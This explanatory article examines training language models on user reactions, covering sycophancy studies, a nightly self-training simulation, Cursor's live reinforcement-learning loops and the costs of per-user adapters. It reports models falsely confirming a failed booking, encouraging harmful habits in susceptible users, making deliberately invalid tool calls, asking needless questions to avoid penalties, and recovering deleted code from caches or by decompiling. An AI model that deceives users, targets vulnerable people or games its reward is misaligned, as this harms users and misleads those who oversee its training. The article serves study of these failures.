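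Users may approve of a conversation even when it may have harmed them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. An automatic classifier picked out those that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for instance by confirming that others were persecuting them. Users gave these a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, and many of those users expressed regret. Users who now believe a falsehood see no reason to mark the conversation down.

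The study couldn't show how the same people would have rated a better answer. It also tested one of the reward models that Anthropic uses in training, which rewards helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out harmful replies of this kind. Choosing the answers that the reward model scored highest did not much change the share of harmful ones. The reward model therefore did not favour such answers as strongly as raw ratings would, but it did not discourage them either.

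### Different answers for susceptible users

A model that flatters everyone is fairly easy to notice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that training on ratings can also produce a model that misbehaves with only a few people. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in repeated rounds. In each round, other language models played users and rated the latest version's answers, and the researchers used those ratings for preference tuning.

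In one setting, the model was booking a trip when the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model reported it. After a few rounds, the model was telling users that the booking had gone through.

In another setting, users described problems such as drug use, as they might to a therapist. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2 per cent rewarded the model for encouraging the harmful habit. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Ratings from the other 98 per cent did not prevent this, just as honest votes often fail to correct a planted lie. The background descriptions worked like the trigger phrases that attackers plant in poisoned documents, although nobody intended this effect.

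Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after the training. The model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored no differently from the original model. Adding conventional safety examples improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the model stopped giving false confirmations but started talking users out of booking at all.

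The researchers simulated these users and deliberately made some of them easy to exploit. The same kinds of behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights, but it is unknown how often real ratings would produce such behaviour in a commercial chatbot.

### The case for using ratings

OpenAI still describes thumbs ratings as often useful, and Meta's experiment gives a reason to collect them. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in users' heart reactions. Meta can therefore predict whether users will like a new version before releasing it, but it needs other tests to check whether the answers are true.

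Liu and colleagues also tried preference tuning directly on users' praise and complaints, with mixed results. Training on conversations from LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots, lowered Vicuna-7B's score on the harder WildBench questions from 26.0 to 21.3 and left its MT-Bench score unchanged. Training on WildChat conversations raised the MT-Bench score of Mistral-7B, which started much lower, from 3.09 to 5.08.

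Careful filtering makes user feedback more useful. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sorted 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 82 per cent expressed no clear verdict on the previous answer, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent positive. They extracted 186,000 reactions from a larger set and trained reward models on them. On a test where an answer's style can mislead, their larger model chose the better answer 69.7 per cent of the time, against 62.8 per cent for the best conventional reward model they tested. It did worse than most of the conventional models on another standard test. Peng and colleagues suggest that it did well on the first test because users complain about long answers that are wrong.

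The filtering had to be thorough. About 572 of the complaints were about answers that had properly refused a request, and the researchers corrected the labels on these complaints. Without this correction, their smaller model's score on recognising proper refusals fell from 90.4 to 28.5, although the mislabelled complaints were only about 0.3 per cent of the data.

A company could avoid users' preference for agreement by replacing them with an AI judge, but it would lose some of what users know. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare two revisions of a faulty answer, only one of which fixed the fault. It chose the right one 88 per cent of the time when it could also fix the fault unaided, but 72 per cent when it had needed a user's feedback to do so. An AI judge is therefore less reliable on the errors for which a company most needs user feedback.

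### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in its use of feedback, but it did not promise to stop training on ratings. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give expert testers more influence and offer some updates to volunteers first. Problems with a model's behaviour can now block a release even when the A/B results are good.

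GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and outside experts judged it safer for people in distress. Some users found it cold. Other companies also still train models on people's judgments. Sharma and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that human feedback is still central to training after pretraining, alongside examples that models generate from written principles.

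OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes how the company now measures success. OpenAI cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came to do, but it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT warned staff in October 2025 that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and circulated a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. HH had also done well at getting users to return daily.

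## A small model trained every night on its users' reactions

OpenAI decided when to update GPT-4o, and its staff tested each candidate before release. A more automatic system would train a model every night on whatever its users had approved of that day, with nobody checking. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated this in 127 runs lasting from two weeks to a year.

The learners were Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights. These are tiny by 2026 standards, but they can run on a phone or laptop, so users' conversations would not have to leave the device. In the main experiments, a night's training took one to four minutes on a single graphics card.

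### One day in the simulation

Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day the model received 30 shopping requests. For each one, it searched and browsed until it bought something or used up its 15 steps, and then a simulated user reacted in words. A judge decided which attempts would become lessons. Overnight, the program trained a LoRA adapter on the new lessons and replayed recent ones, for up to 150 training steps in all. In the morning the model took an exam on 50 requests that were never used in training, scored from 0 to 100 by how well its purchases matched the requests.

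The first experiment compared four judges, with up to five runs each, and a model that received no training.

| Judge | What the judge uses | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The benchmark's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The type of reaction the user gave, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and what it bought | 27.0 |
| The model with the user's words | The same, plus the user's comment | 23.1 |
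| No training | – | 14.2 |

No real product has a true-outcome judge for everything it does, so that row is an upper limit. When any other judge rejected an attempt, the model tried again with a hint. If the judge accepted the second attempt, that attempt became a lesson, and the program also used both attempts for preference tuning.

The model learned a narrow skill, mainly how to finish a purchase. Before training, it bought something on only 19 per cent of exam tasks, mostly because it ran out of steps. After two weeks with the true-outcome judge, it bought something on 99 per cent, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. In the runs that collapsed, the model had almost stopped buying.

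### Why the model could not judge itself

At first, self-judging worked almost as well as the true outcome. By day 7, the average score was 55 when the model judged alone, 45 when it also had the user's words, and 62 with the true outcome. By day 14, every self-judged run had fallen below its day-7 score.

The decline persisted. Kongsilp started five new year-long runs, with the model judging itself and reading the user's words. Their average peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to its starting level of 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A single run with the true-outcome judge stayed between 55 and 64 from the second week on.

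Adapters designed to protect old learning did not help much. Kongsilp tried halving the learning rate every four days, and also tried freezing the adapter every two days and adding a new one. Scores still fell from about 50 on day 7 to between 26 and 38 on day 14.

### A separate reader of reactions

Kongsilp then used a second small model, which this section calls the reader, to judge the users' reactions. Its weights stay fixed during a run, so the learner's mistakes can't corrupt it. The reader receives the user's request, comment and next action, such as leaving or repeating the request, but not what the learner did. It classifies the reaction as approval, disapproval or unclear, and only approval produces a lesson.

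The first version learned from satisfaction labels on real chats. Kongsilp tested it with simulated users who reacted plainly to the outcome. Its runs averaged 39.7 on day 14, compared with 16.1 for self-judging in the same experiment.

The next experiment used more realistic simulated users, who sometimes gave up politely, settled for a poor result or moved on without comment. Kongsilp also built a second version of the reader, trained on labels from a larger model. In one attempt, a shopper asked for men's loafers, the learner bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this reaction the highest possible score. Three of the five runs trained on one to three such thank-yous on the first night. Their exam scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next morning and never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57.

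The third version first checks whether the reaction clearly judges the result. Sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort don't count. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0 per cent of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8 per cent for the second version. The test somewhat overstates its accuracy, because Kongsilp had seen the earlier failure and put an almost identical thank-you in the labelling instructions. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 of the runs trained on true outcomes. The fifth trained on one polite give-up on the first night and fell to 0.

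A larger model would not necessarily classify the reactions more accurately. The 32-billion-weight model that supplied the labels classified about half of the sarcastic reactions and about half of the politely unhappy ones as approval, although it had written them itself.

### How one bad lesson leads to more

In ordinary fine-tuning, the examples stay the same if the model gets worse. Here, the model's attempts today become its lessons tonight, so a decline in its ability also lowers the quality of its training data. If the model succeeds at a share s of its tasks, and the judge accepts a share a of the successes and b of the failures, then

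failures as a share of lessons = b(1 − s) / (as + b(1 − s))

Suppose the judge always accepts 60 per cent of successes and 5 per cent of failures. These invented figures give the following average results for 30 tasks.

| Model's success rate | Good lessons | Bad lessons | Bad lessons as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10.8 | 0.6 | 5% |
| 20% | 3.6 | 1.2 | 25% |
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.4 | 61% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. But a weaker model produces more failures for the judge to accept by mistake and fewer successes to offset them, and training on those failures can weaken the model further. Replay, which normally protects old abilities, then keeps the wrongly accepted failures in the training data. In the early experiments, each step also counted as a separate example, so a failed attempt of 15 steps could count five times as much as a successful purchase made in three. Kongsilp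 removed this imbalance in a variant with the second reader, and two of the five runs still collapsed.

The first night is especially risky because the model is still weak and has few lessons. Of the 20 runs that used any version of the reader in WebShop, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or less. None of the other 13 collapsed in this way.

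Across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final exam scores. The Spearman correlation, which compares the two rankings, was −0.81, where −1 would mean the pattern always held. Without the true-outcome runs, it was −0.61. Part of the correlation is circular, since a model that has already collapsed can supply only failures as lessons, as the table shows. The first-night comparison is better evidence that bad lessons cause the collapse, because all the runs started at about the same level.

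In the self-judged runs, between 17 and 47 per cent of the lessons were failures, but the runs with the fewest failures did not reliably finish higher. Failures may therefore explain only part of these runs' decline. Preference tuning, which the true-outcome runs did not have, may also have contributed.

### Accurate lessons, but too few of them

Kongsilp extended the strict reader's runs to 60 days. The four runs that had done well fell from 53–60 on day 14 to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60, by then no better than self-judging. The true-outcome runs were still at 62. Yet only 2 to 10 per cent of the strict reader's lessons were failures.

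This accuracy left the learner with little to train on. The strict reader accepted only 10 to 13 per cent of the model's successful attempts, which produced about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 from the true-outcome judge. A less strict reader would accept more of the successes, but also more failures for which users had politely thanked the model.

Kongsilp doesn't know why the runs declined. A scarcity of lessons may not fully explain it, because the first reader supplied at most seven in two weeks and four of its five runs still reached 34 to 59. But those runs ended on day 14, before the strict reader's runs began to decline.

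The replay schedule may be the cause. The store of 150 steps holds about 40 to 50 lessons. At 20 lessons a day, each one drops out after two or three nights. At two a day, each stays for about three weeks, and the program can train on it every night. The adapter may then fit those few attempts too closely. Kongsilp proposes testing this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

### Users who cannot see the result

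In WebShop, the simulated users knew whether the purchase was right. But Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the model changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. Gemini 3 Flash, from another company, played the customers. One customer asked the model to cancel all their flights. The model didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed. The strict reader correctly recognised the thanks as sincere, so the failed conversation became a training example.

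About 80 per cent of the conversations it accepted were failures of this kind. Over 30 days, the larger learner's success rate across all exam tasks fell from 23 to 4 per cent. Even before any training, the reader had detected approval more often after failed airline tasks (30 per cent) than after successful ones (6 per cent). The correct response to some airline requests is a refusal, and customers are probably less likely to thank an agent for one.

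Even with the true-outcome judge and only correct lessons, the larger learner's overall success rate fell from 23 to 13 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, which were easier for it than retail ones. It improved on airline tasks, from 28 to 35 per cent, but fell from 32 to 10 per cent on telecom tasks, which it never practised. Each condition had only three runs, and Kongsilp ran no untrained model for comparison, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

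Real people make similar misjudgments. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customers in an earlier version of the test. They considered the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the benchmark had scored as failures. The benchmark sometimes rejects valid solutions, so the customers were not wrong in all of these cases.

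Interpreting users' reactions better can't recover information the users never had. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a theoretical study, shows that feedback from people who see only part of the outcome can train a model to make its work look better than it is. Even a trainer who knows exactly what those people could see may not be able to infer what they would have wanted with full information. Kongsilp suggests learning from later events, such as a returned item or a cancelled booking, which would reveal some hidden failures.

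Praise for a real success can also teach a model too broad a rule, because the praise doesn't show why the action was right. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this in models with up to 120 billion weights.

### Do larger models last longer?

Kongsilp's learners were very small, and a larger model might judge its own work better. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the ones in WebShop. Zhou and colleagues found that language models playing customers were generally more polite than people. GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15 per cent for people. Real users might therefore thank a failing agent less often. The judges were simplified versions of published methods, and the original versions might do better.

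Studies of larger models over many rounds give mixed results. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on programming problems, rewarding code that passed its tests. In one continuous run, the larger model's success rate rose from 25 to 81 per cent in 50 steps and then fell almost to zero by step 200. The reward was accurate throughout. Lin thinks the model became too specialised in a few patterns that had earned rewards.

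Lin also ran ten short, successive rounds of training. The larger model ended at an average of 11.8 per cent with the basic method, and at 22.2 per cent when each round continued from the previous round's best checkpoint. A different reinforcement learning method reached 20.7 per cent. Combining the two changes gave 17.0 per cent, because one of the three runs collapsed in the last round. Kongsilp's true-outcome run lasted a year, but it used ordinary fine-tuning on successful attempts and a much simpler task. Either difference could explain its stability.

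Repeated training on outputs that passed a check has also worked for planning. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) reports large gains when each new model trains on valid solutions from earlier models.

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest comparison to nightly training, though with a far larger model, Kimi-K2.5. The system trains a LoRA adapter while the user is asleep, in a meeting or away from the keyboard, and also writes reusable instructions into the model's context. Over 30 simulated workdays, accuracy was 21.4 per cent with neither method, 28.3 per cent with the instructions alone and 40.6 per cent with both. The model received the results of automated checks on each previous task, so the system did not have to interpret a user's politeness. The system trained the weights for only five days, which is too short to detect a decline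 like the one in the strict reader's runs. The model also became slightly worse at multiple-choice questions as it improved at editing files.

Meta has repeatedly retrained a chatbot on conversations with real users, but with people checking each version. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of this social chatbot, which has 70 billion weights. Seven of the eight versions released after its public launch increased users' engagement. But by the seventh version, the model scored 50.5 per cent on a hard mathematics test, against 68.0 for the Llama model it came from.

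Trained annotators supplied the main reward. Nie and colleagues used predictions of users' reactions only to help choose training examples, because they judged these predictions unsafe as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users often don't give a thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a useful clarifying question, but save it for the final answer, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups would learn to ask fewer questions.

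Engagement per active user still fell by 2.9 per cent in an A/B test of version 12, even though the reward model preferred it to its predecessor in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on users' conversations. The team then treated any preference rate above 65 per cent as a warning sign, and later versions improved again. Kongsilp's system had no such safeguard. It used the exams only to measure the model, not to undo a bad night's training.

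## Cursor's code models, retrained on users several times a day

In Kongsilp's simulation, none of the models that trained on users' reactions for a month or more kept its gains. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained models on real users' reactions since 2025. It releases the new weights within hours and reports that its models improved. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026) and has since renamed the product Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026). Cursor has described training two models on users' reactions. Tab is a small model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Composer is a much larger model that works as an agent, reading files, running commands and changing code on request.

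### Learning when to suggest nothing

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows its suggestion, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, and a more capable model can't eliminate them. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the code written so far sometimes doesn't reveal what the programmer will do next, and that the model should then suggest nothing.

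One solution is a separate filter. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. It hid any suggestion that scored below 15 per cent. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to train Tab itself to make fewer poor suggestions. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

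0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is 0.15 for showing a suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance, and −0.15 for one with a 10 per cent chance. The model therefore gets the most reward by showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Cursor can move this threshold by changing the rewards. For example, rewards of 0.9 for acceptance and −0.1 for rejection would lower it to 10 per cent. The reward Cursor actually uses also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

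### From a keypress to a gradient

Backpropagation can't compute how a programmer's decision would change if a weight rose a little. Policy gradient methods avoid the problem by treating the model as a policy, which gives each possible action a probability. The model acts, the trainer records the rewards, and the update follows this rule:

gradient of average reward = average of (reward × gradient of the log probability of the action taken)

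Backpropagation computes the gradient on the right, and the programmer's response provides the reward. The trainer adds this gradient to the weights instead of subtracting it because the aim is to increase the reward.

Suppose a single weight controls how often Tab shows a suggestion in one kind of situation, currently 50 per cent of the time. In the usual set-up, the gradient of the log probability is 0.5 when the model shows the suggestion. An accepted suggestion raises the weight by 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and a rejected one lowers it by 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. In 100 such situations, the model shows 50 suggestions, and the other 50 cases leave the weight unchanged.

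| Chance of acceptance | Accepted | Rejected | Total push on the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 30 | +3.75 |
| 10% | 5 | 45 | −3.75 |

The update makes the first kind of suggestion more common and the second less common. Nobody has to tell the model the chance of acceptance or write a better suggestion.

The rule holds only for on-policy data, because it averages over the current model's own actions. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to find out how programmers respond to it. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

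The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer interruptions. If programmers had accepted a hypothetical 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would make 79 in the same period, of which they would accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70.

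### Five hours from reaction to release

Cursor trains Composer mostly on simulated programming tasks. A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite closely, but the programmer is much harder to imitate, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In March 2026 Cursor described a loop that uses real programmers instead:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and the editor records how they respond. Each cycle collects billions of tokens.
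2. Cursor's software converts these responses into rewards.
3. The trainer computes a change to the model's weights and applies it.
4. The new checkpoint takes a series of automatic tests, to check that it has not become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and begins again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's own engineers. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the typical CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks.

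Distributing the weights so often is difficult because a full copy of Composer 2 is about a terabyte. Cursor worked on this with Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks explains that a training step leaves many weights unchanged, so sending only the changes can make the transfer about 20 times smaller.

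Cursor tested the loop on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test among people using Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The gains in the first two rows are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error. Whether an edit stays in the code is still more informative than a thumbs-up, because it depends on what the programmer does after reading or running the code. But if the reward uses similar signals, the test isn't an independent check, just as OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o wasn't. Cursor hasn't published the full reward, and Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, declined to describe that model's reward in the podcast.

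### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Both reward hacks that Cursor describes let Composer avoid a penalty. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward.

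Suppose success scores 1 and failure −1, and the model has a 20 per cent chance of completing a task. A valid attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while an attempt with a broken call is discarded and counts as 0. Discarded examples don't train the model directly, but each penalty for a valid attempt makes valid attempts less probable on such tasks and broken ones more probable. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

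The second hack was harder to recognise because asking clarifying questions is often useful. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. The model learned to ask a question instead of making a risky edit, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward favoured asking more questions without limit. The share of responses in which Composer edited code began to fall steeply. Cursor's monitoring showed the fall, and the company changed the reward to stop it.

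Tab also gets a reward of 0 for doing nothing, but this is deliberate, because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. A programmer who has asked an agent to fix a bug still has the bug if the agent does nothing. Meta's researchers worried about the opposite error, that a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings would ask too few questions. A model may ask too many or too few questions because of details of the reward unrelated to whether the questions are useful.

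Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, since the model can exploit any flaw in how data is collected or rewards are calculated. They argue that live training also makes hacks easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and react badly when it isn't. Each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that helps Cursor improve the training.

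The argument works for faults that users can see. Someone who asks for an edit and gets a third question instead will probably complain. But a programmer may keep code with a missing security check for months, and rewarding the model for edits that stay in the code would then reinforce the omission. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model only if the reward captures what users want. They also say that Cursor's monitoring, not users' complaints, revealed that the model was asking too many questions.

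Monitoring can also catch hacks in simulations. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from working programs and rewarded the model for rebuilding them. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model once recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled a program to reconstruct the code it needed. Cursor found both tricks using AI agents that monitored the training.

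### Why most of the training is still simulated

The podcast gives several reasons why live training can't replace simulation. One is that in a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the trainer can compare the results. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.75, so a success is only 0.25 above average and a failure is 0.75 below it. This shows the trainer that the task was fairly easy and that the failures deserve attention. A real programmer makes a request once and gets one attempt, so the trainer can't tell whether a success means that the model did well or that the task was easy. Cursor therefore needs very large batches to see any progress.

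Live training is also inefficient because the data must come from the current checkpoint, so the training computers sit idle while users produce it. In a simulation, they can keep training on attempts from slightly older checkpoints. A failed attempt in a simulation wastes only computing time, whereas in live training a customer receives the faulty work.

Cassano explains that the model has to be good before live training starts, because people won't use a bad model and so won't provide feedback. Dzhulgakov calls the live stage the "cherry on top". Kongsilp's learners, by contrast, failed most of their tasks on the first day.

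### Turning a hint into a change in the weights

It is hard to tell from a reward for a whole session which step went wrong. An agent's work on one request can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a single bad tool call among hundreds hardly affects the final score. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor added a method that corrects individual steps in words.

Suppose the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives the error "Tool not found" and carries on. The trainer returns to the moment before the mistake and inserts a short hint into the context, such as a reminder of which tools are available. With the hint, the model might give the nonexistent tool a probability of 5 per cent instead of 70 (these figures are invented). The trainer then removes the hint and adjusts the weights to move the model's probabilities towards those it gave with the hint. The loss for that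 step alone is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and the usual reward for the whole session still applies. This is a form of self-distillation, because the same model is both teacher and student.

Training with hints is much closer to training on a written correction than training with a numerical reward is, because the hint specifies what the model should have done. But it works only if the model follows the hint. *OPRD* (2026), which proposes a similar technique called on-policy reminder distillation, notes that coding models may ignore requirements and error messages already in their context, so its technique first trains the model to respond to such reminders. Cursor chose which behaviours to correct, including coding style and how Composer communicates. It doesn't describe using its customers' own corrections as hints.

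*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on an independent index of coding tests, with 63 points against 67 for Claude Opus 4.7. It cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus. These results are probably due mostly to the simulated training and to Kimi K2.5, the open model on which Cursor built Composer.

### What Cursor and its rivals did next

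Robinson (2026), who works on model behaviour at Cursor, describes a slower way the company also uses feedback in *Recursive Model Improvement*. Users rate responses and write comments, which Cursor sorts by the weakness they reveal and uses to design new tests and harder training tasks for a later model. A written complaint can therefore influence the weights, but only after Cursor's staff have turned it into a more general training task.

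Since July 2026 Cursor has concentrated on larger models trained with SpaceXAI, the AI division of its new owner. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of the first, Grok 4.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the model was trained on trillions of tokens from Cursor, including records of programmers working with agents, and its reinforcement learning took place in constructed environments. An old copy of Cursor's code also got into the training data by accident. This gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench, so Cursor left that score out of its comparison.

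Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer round of reinforcement learning, with more weight on problems that take many hours. Neither announcement mentions updates from live reactions, so it is unclear whether the five-hour loop applies to these models. Long tasks would slow such a loop, because someone who leaves an agent to work may return only after several hours, while Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a finished result. It will be clearer only if the user checks the work, and Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, describes verification as a growing bottleneck in software development with AI.

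*RL in Real Life*, an article by the venture capital firm Greylock, names Cognition as another early company to tune code suggestions on users' acceptances as they came in. Microsoft was more cautious with Copilot. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how another language model grades the suggestions during reinforcement learning, while Microsoft measures users' reactions in A/B tests of finished versions. The newest model, together with changes to the editor, reduced dismissed suggestions per user by about 10 per cent, though this result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In a separate test, Microsoft reduced dismissals by 22 per cent without changing the model's weights, by stopping the editor from showing ignored suggestions again.

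### Why the loop works, and what it leaves out

Cursor can retrain this often partly because its models have a narrow job. Cassano says the company cares only about software engineering inside Cursor, so it matters little if an update makes Composer worse at history or poetry. A general chatbot would need to protect those abilities too. Code is also easier to test automatically, since a computer can run a program and check its output. If a new checkpoint fails its tests, Cursor can keep using the old one, and if a fault appears after release, it can restore an earlier version.

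The signals are quick and fairly informative. A programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion within seconds, and often finds out soon after whether the code works. Individual reactions are unreliable, but Cursor has a great many of them. Random errors in an average shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so 10,000 reactions give an estimate ten times as precise as 100. More data would not correct a mistake that most programmers share, or stop an organised group from deliberately accepting bad code for a library that few others use. Cursor's accounts of the two loops don't discuss deliberate poisoning.

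The same averaging prevents the loop from storing one person's correction. At 400 million requests a day, Tab handles about 33 million in two hours. Even if only 1 per cent led to a suggestion, a single rejection would be one of about 330,000 reactions used for the next update. Suppose an engineer at Halvern tells Composer that the company has renamed a function in its lift-control software. The loop may count the message as a dissatisfied follow-up and make the old name very slightly less probable, but the reward is a number and doesn't contain the new name. The next checkpoint will almost certainly make the same mistake unless the new name is in the code it reads before answering.

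## Separate weights for every user: cost and privacy

If Halvern's engineer had a private copy of Composer, Cursor could train that copy on the function's new name without affecting anyone else. A troll's lies would spoil only the troll's copy, and the trainer would not have to decide whether one person's request for vegan recipes applies to everybody. Whether a company can afford this depends on how many weights are private.

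### A full copy for each user

Companies commonly store each weight in 2 bytes while a model is answering questions, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, ran a model of this size on two graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 GB of memory each, which left only about 20 GB for everything else. With four GPUs they more than doubled its output, because memory had been the bottleneck.

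Training a model needs far more memory than running it. Adam, the usual method for taking gradient steps, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. A common set-up uses 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 4 for each average. That makes 16 bytes per weight, or 1.12 TB for a model with 70 billion weights, not counting the intermediate results the model computes as it processes the text.

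Training on a token also takes about three times as much computation as reading it. To read a token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. Backpropagation then needs about twice as many operations as reading, because it both carries the error back through each layer and computes a gradient for each weight.

Full copies for a million users would fill 140 petabytes, or 140 GB each. In July 2026, Thinking Machines' training service, Tinker, charged $0.10 per GB a month for storage (Huynh, 2026, *Tinker Model Pricing*). At that price, storing one user's copy would cost $14 a month. Some subscribers might pay that, but the company running the model would also have to load the copy into GPU memory whenever its owner asked a question.

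### An adapter for each user

With LoRA, each user's private weights are only the small tables B and A. Suppose a weight table W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67.1 million weights. At width 16, B and A together have 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 weights. If the company adapts four such tables in each of 80 layers, each user gets 83.9 million private weights.

| | Full copy | LoRA adapter |
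|---|---|---|
| Storage for one user | 140 GB | 168 MB |
| Storage for a million users | 140 petabytes | 168 TB |
| Storage price per user per month | $14 | 1.7 cents |
| Memory for training | 1.12 TB | 1.3 GB, plus 140 GB for the shared model |

This adapter is about 0.12 per cent of the size of the model. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.1 to 1 per cent as typical, so this one is at the low end and may be too small for some purposes. Huynh cites research by Thinking Machines that found LoRA as good as full training when the adapter also covers the MLPs and has enough weights for the information in the data. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 2 70B, an adapter of width 16 on every table would take about 414 MB. A larger adapter can learn more, but it usually makes the model forget more.

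LoRA also saves computation, because the trainer doesn't need gradients for the frozen weights. Training should then take about twice as much computation as reading the same text, instead of three times as much. Huynh reports that engineers at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, matched full training with about two-thirds of the computation, which is consistent with this estimate.

Prices are a rougher guide to how the costs of training and reading compare. In January 2026 Tinker, which trains only adapters, charged $0.40 per million tokens to train Qwen3-8B and $0.13 to read, according to a copy of its price list on SkillsMP. Training cost 3.1 times as much as reading. In July Thinking Machines, which owns Tinker, raised its reading prices by about half and most training prices by a tenth, which lowered the ratio to about 2.3.

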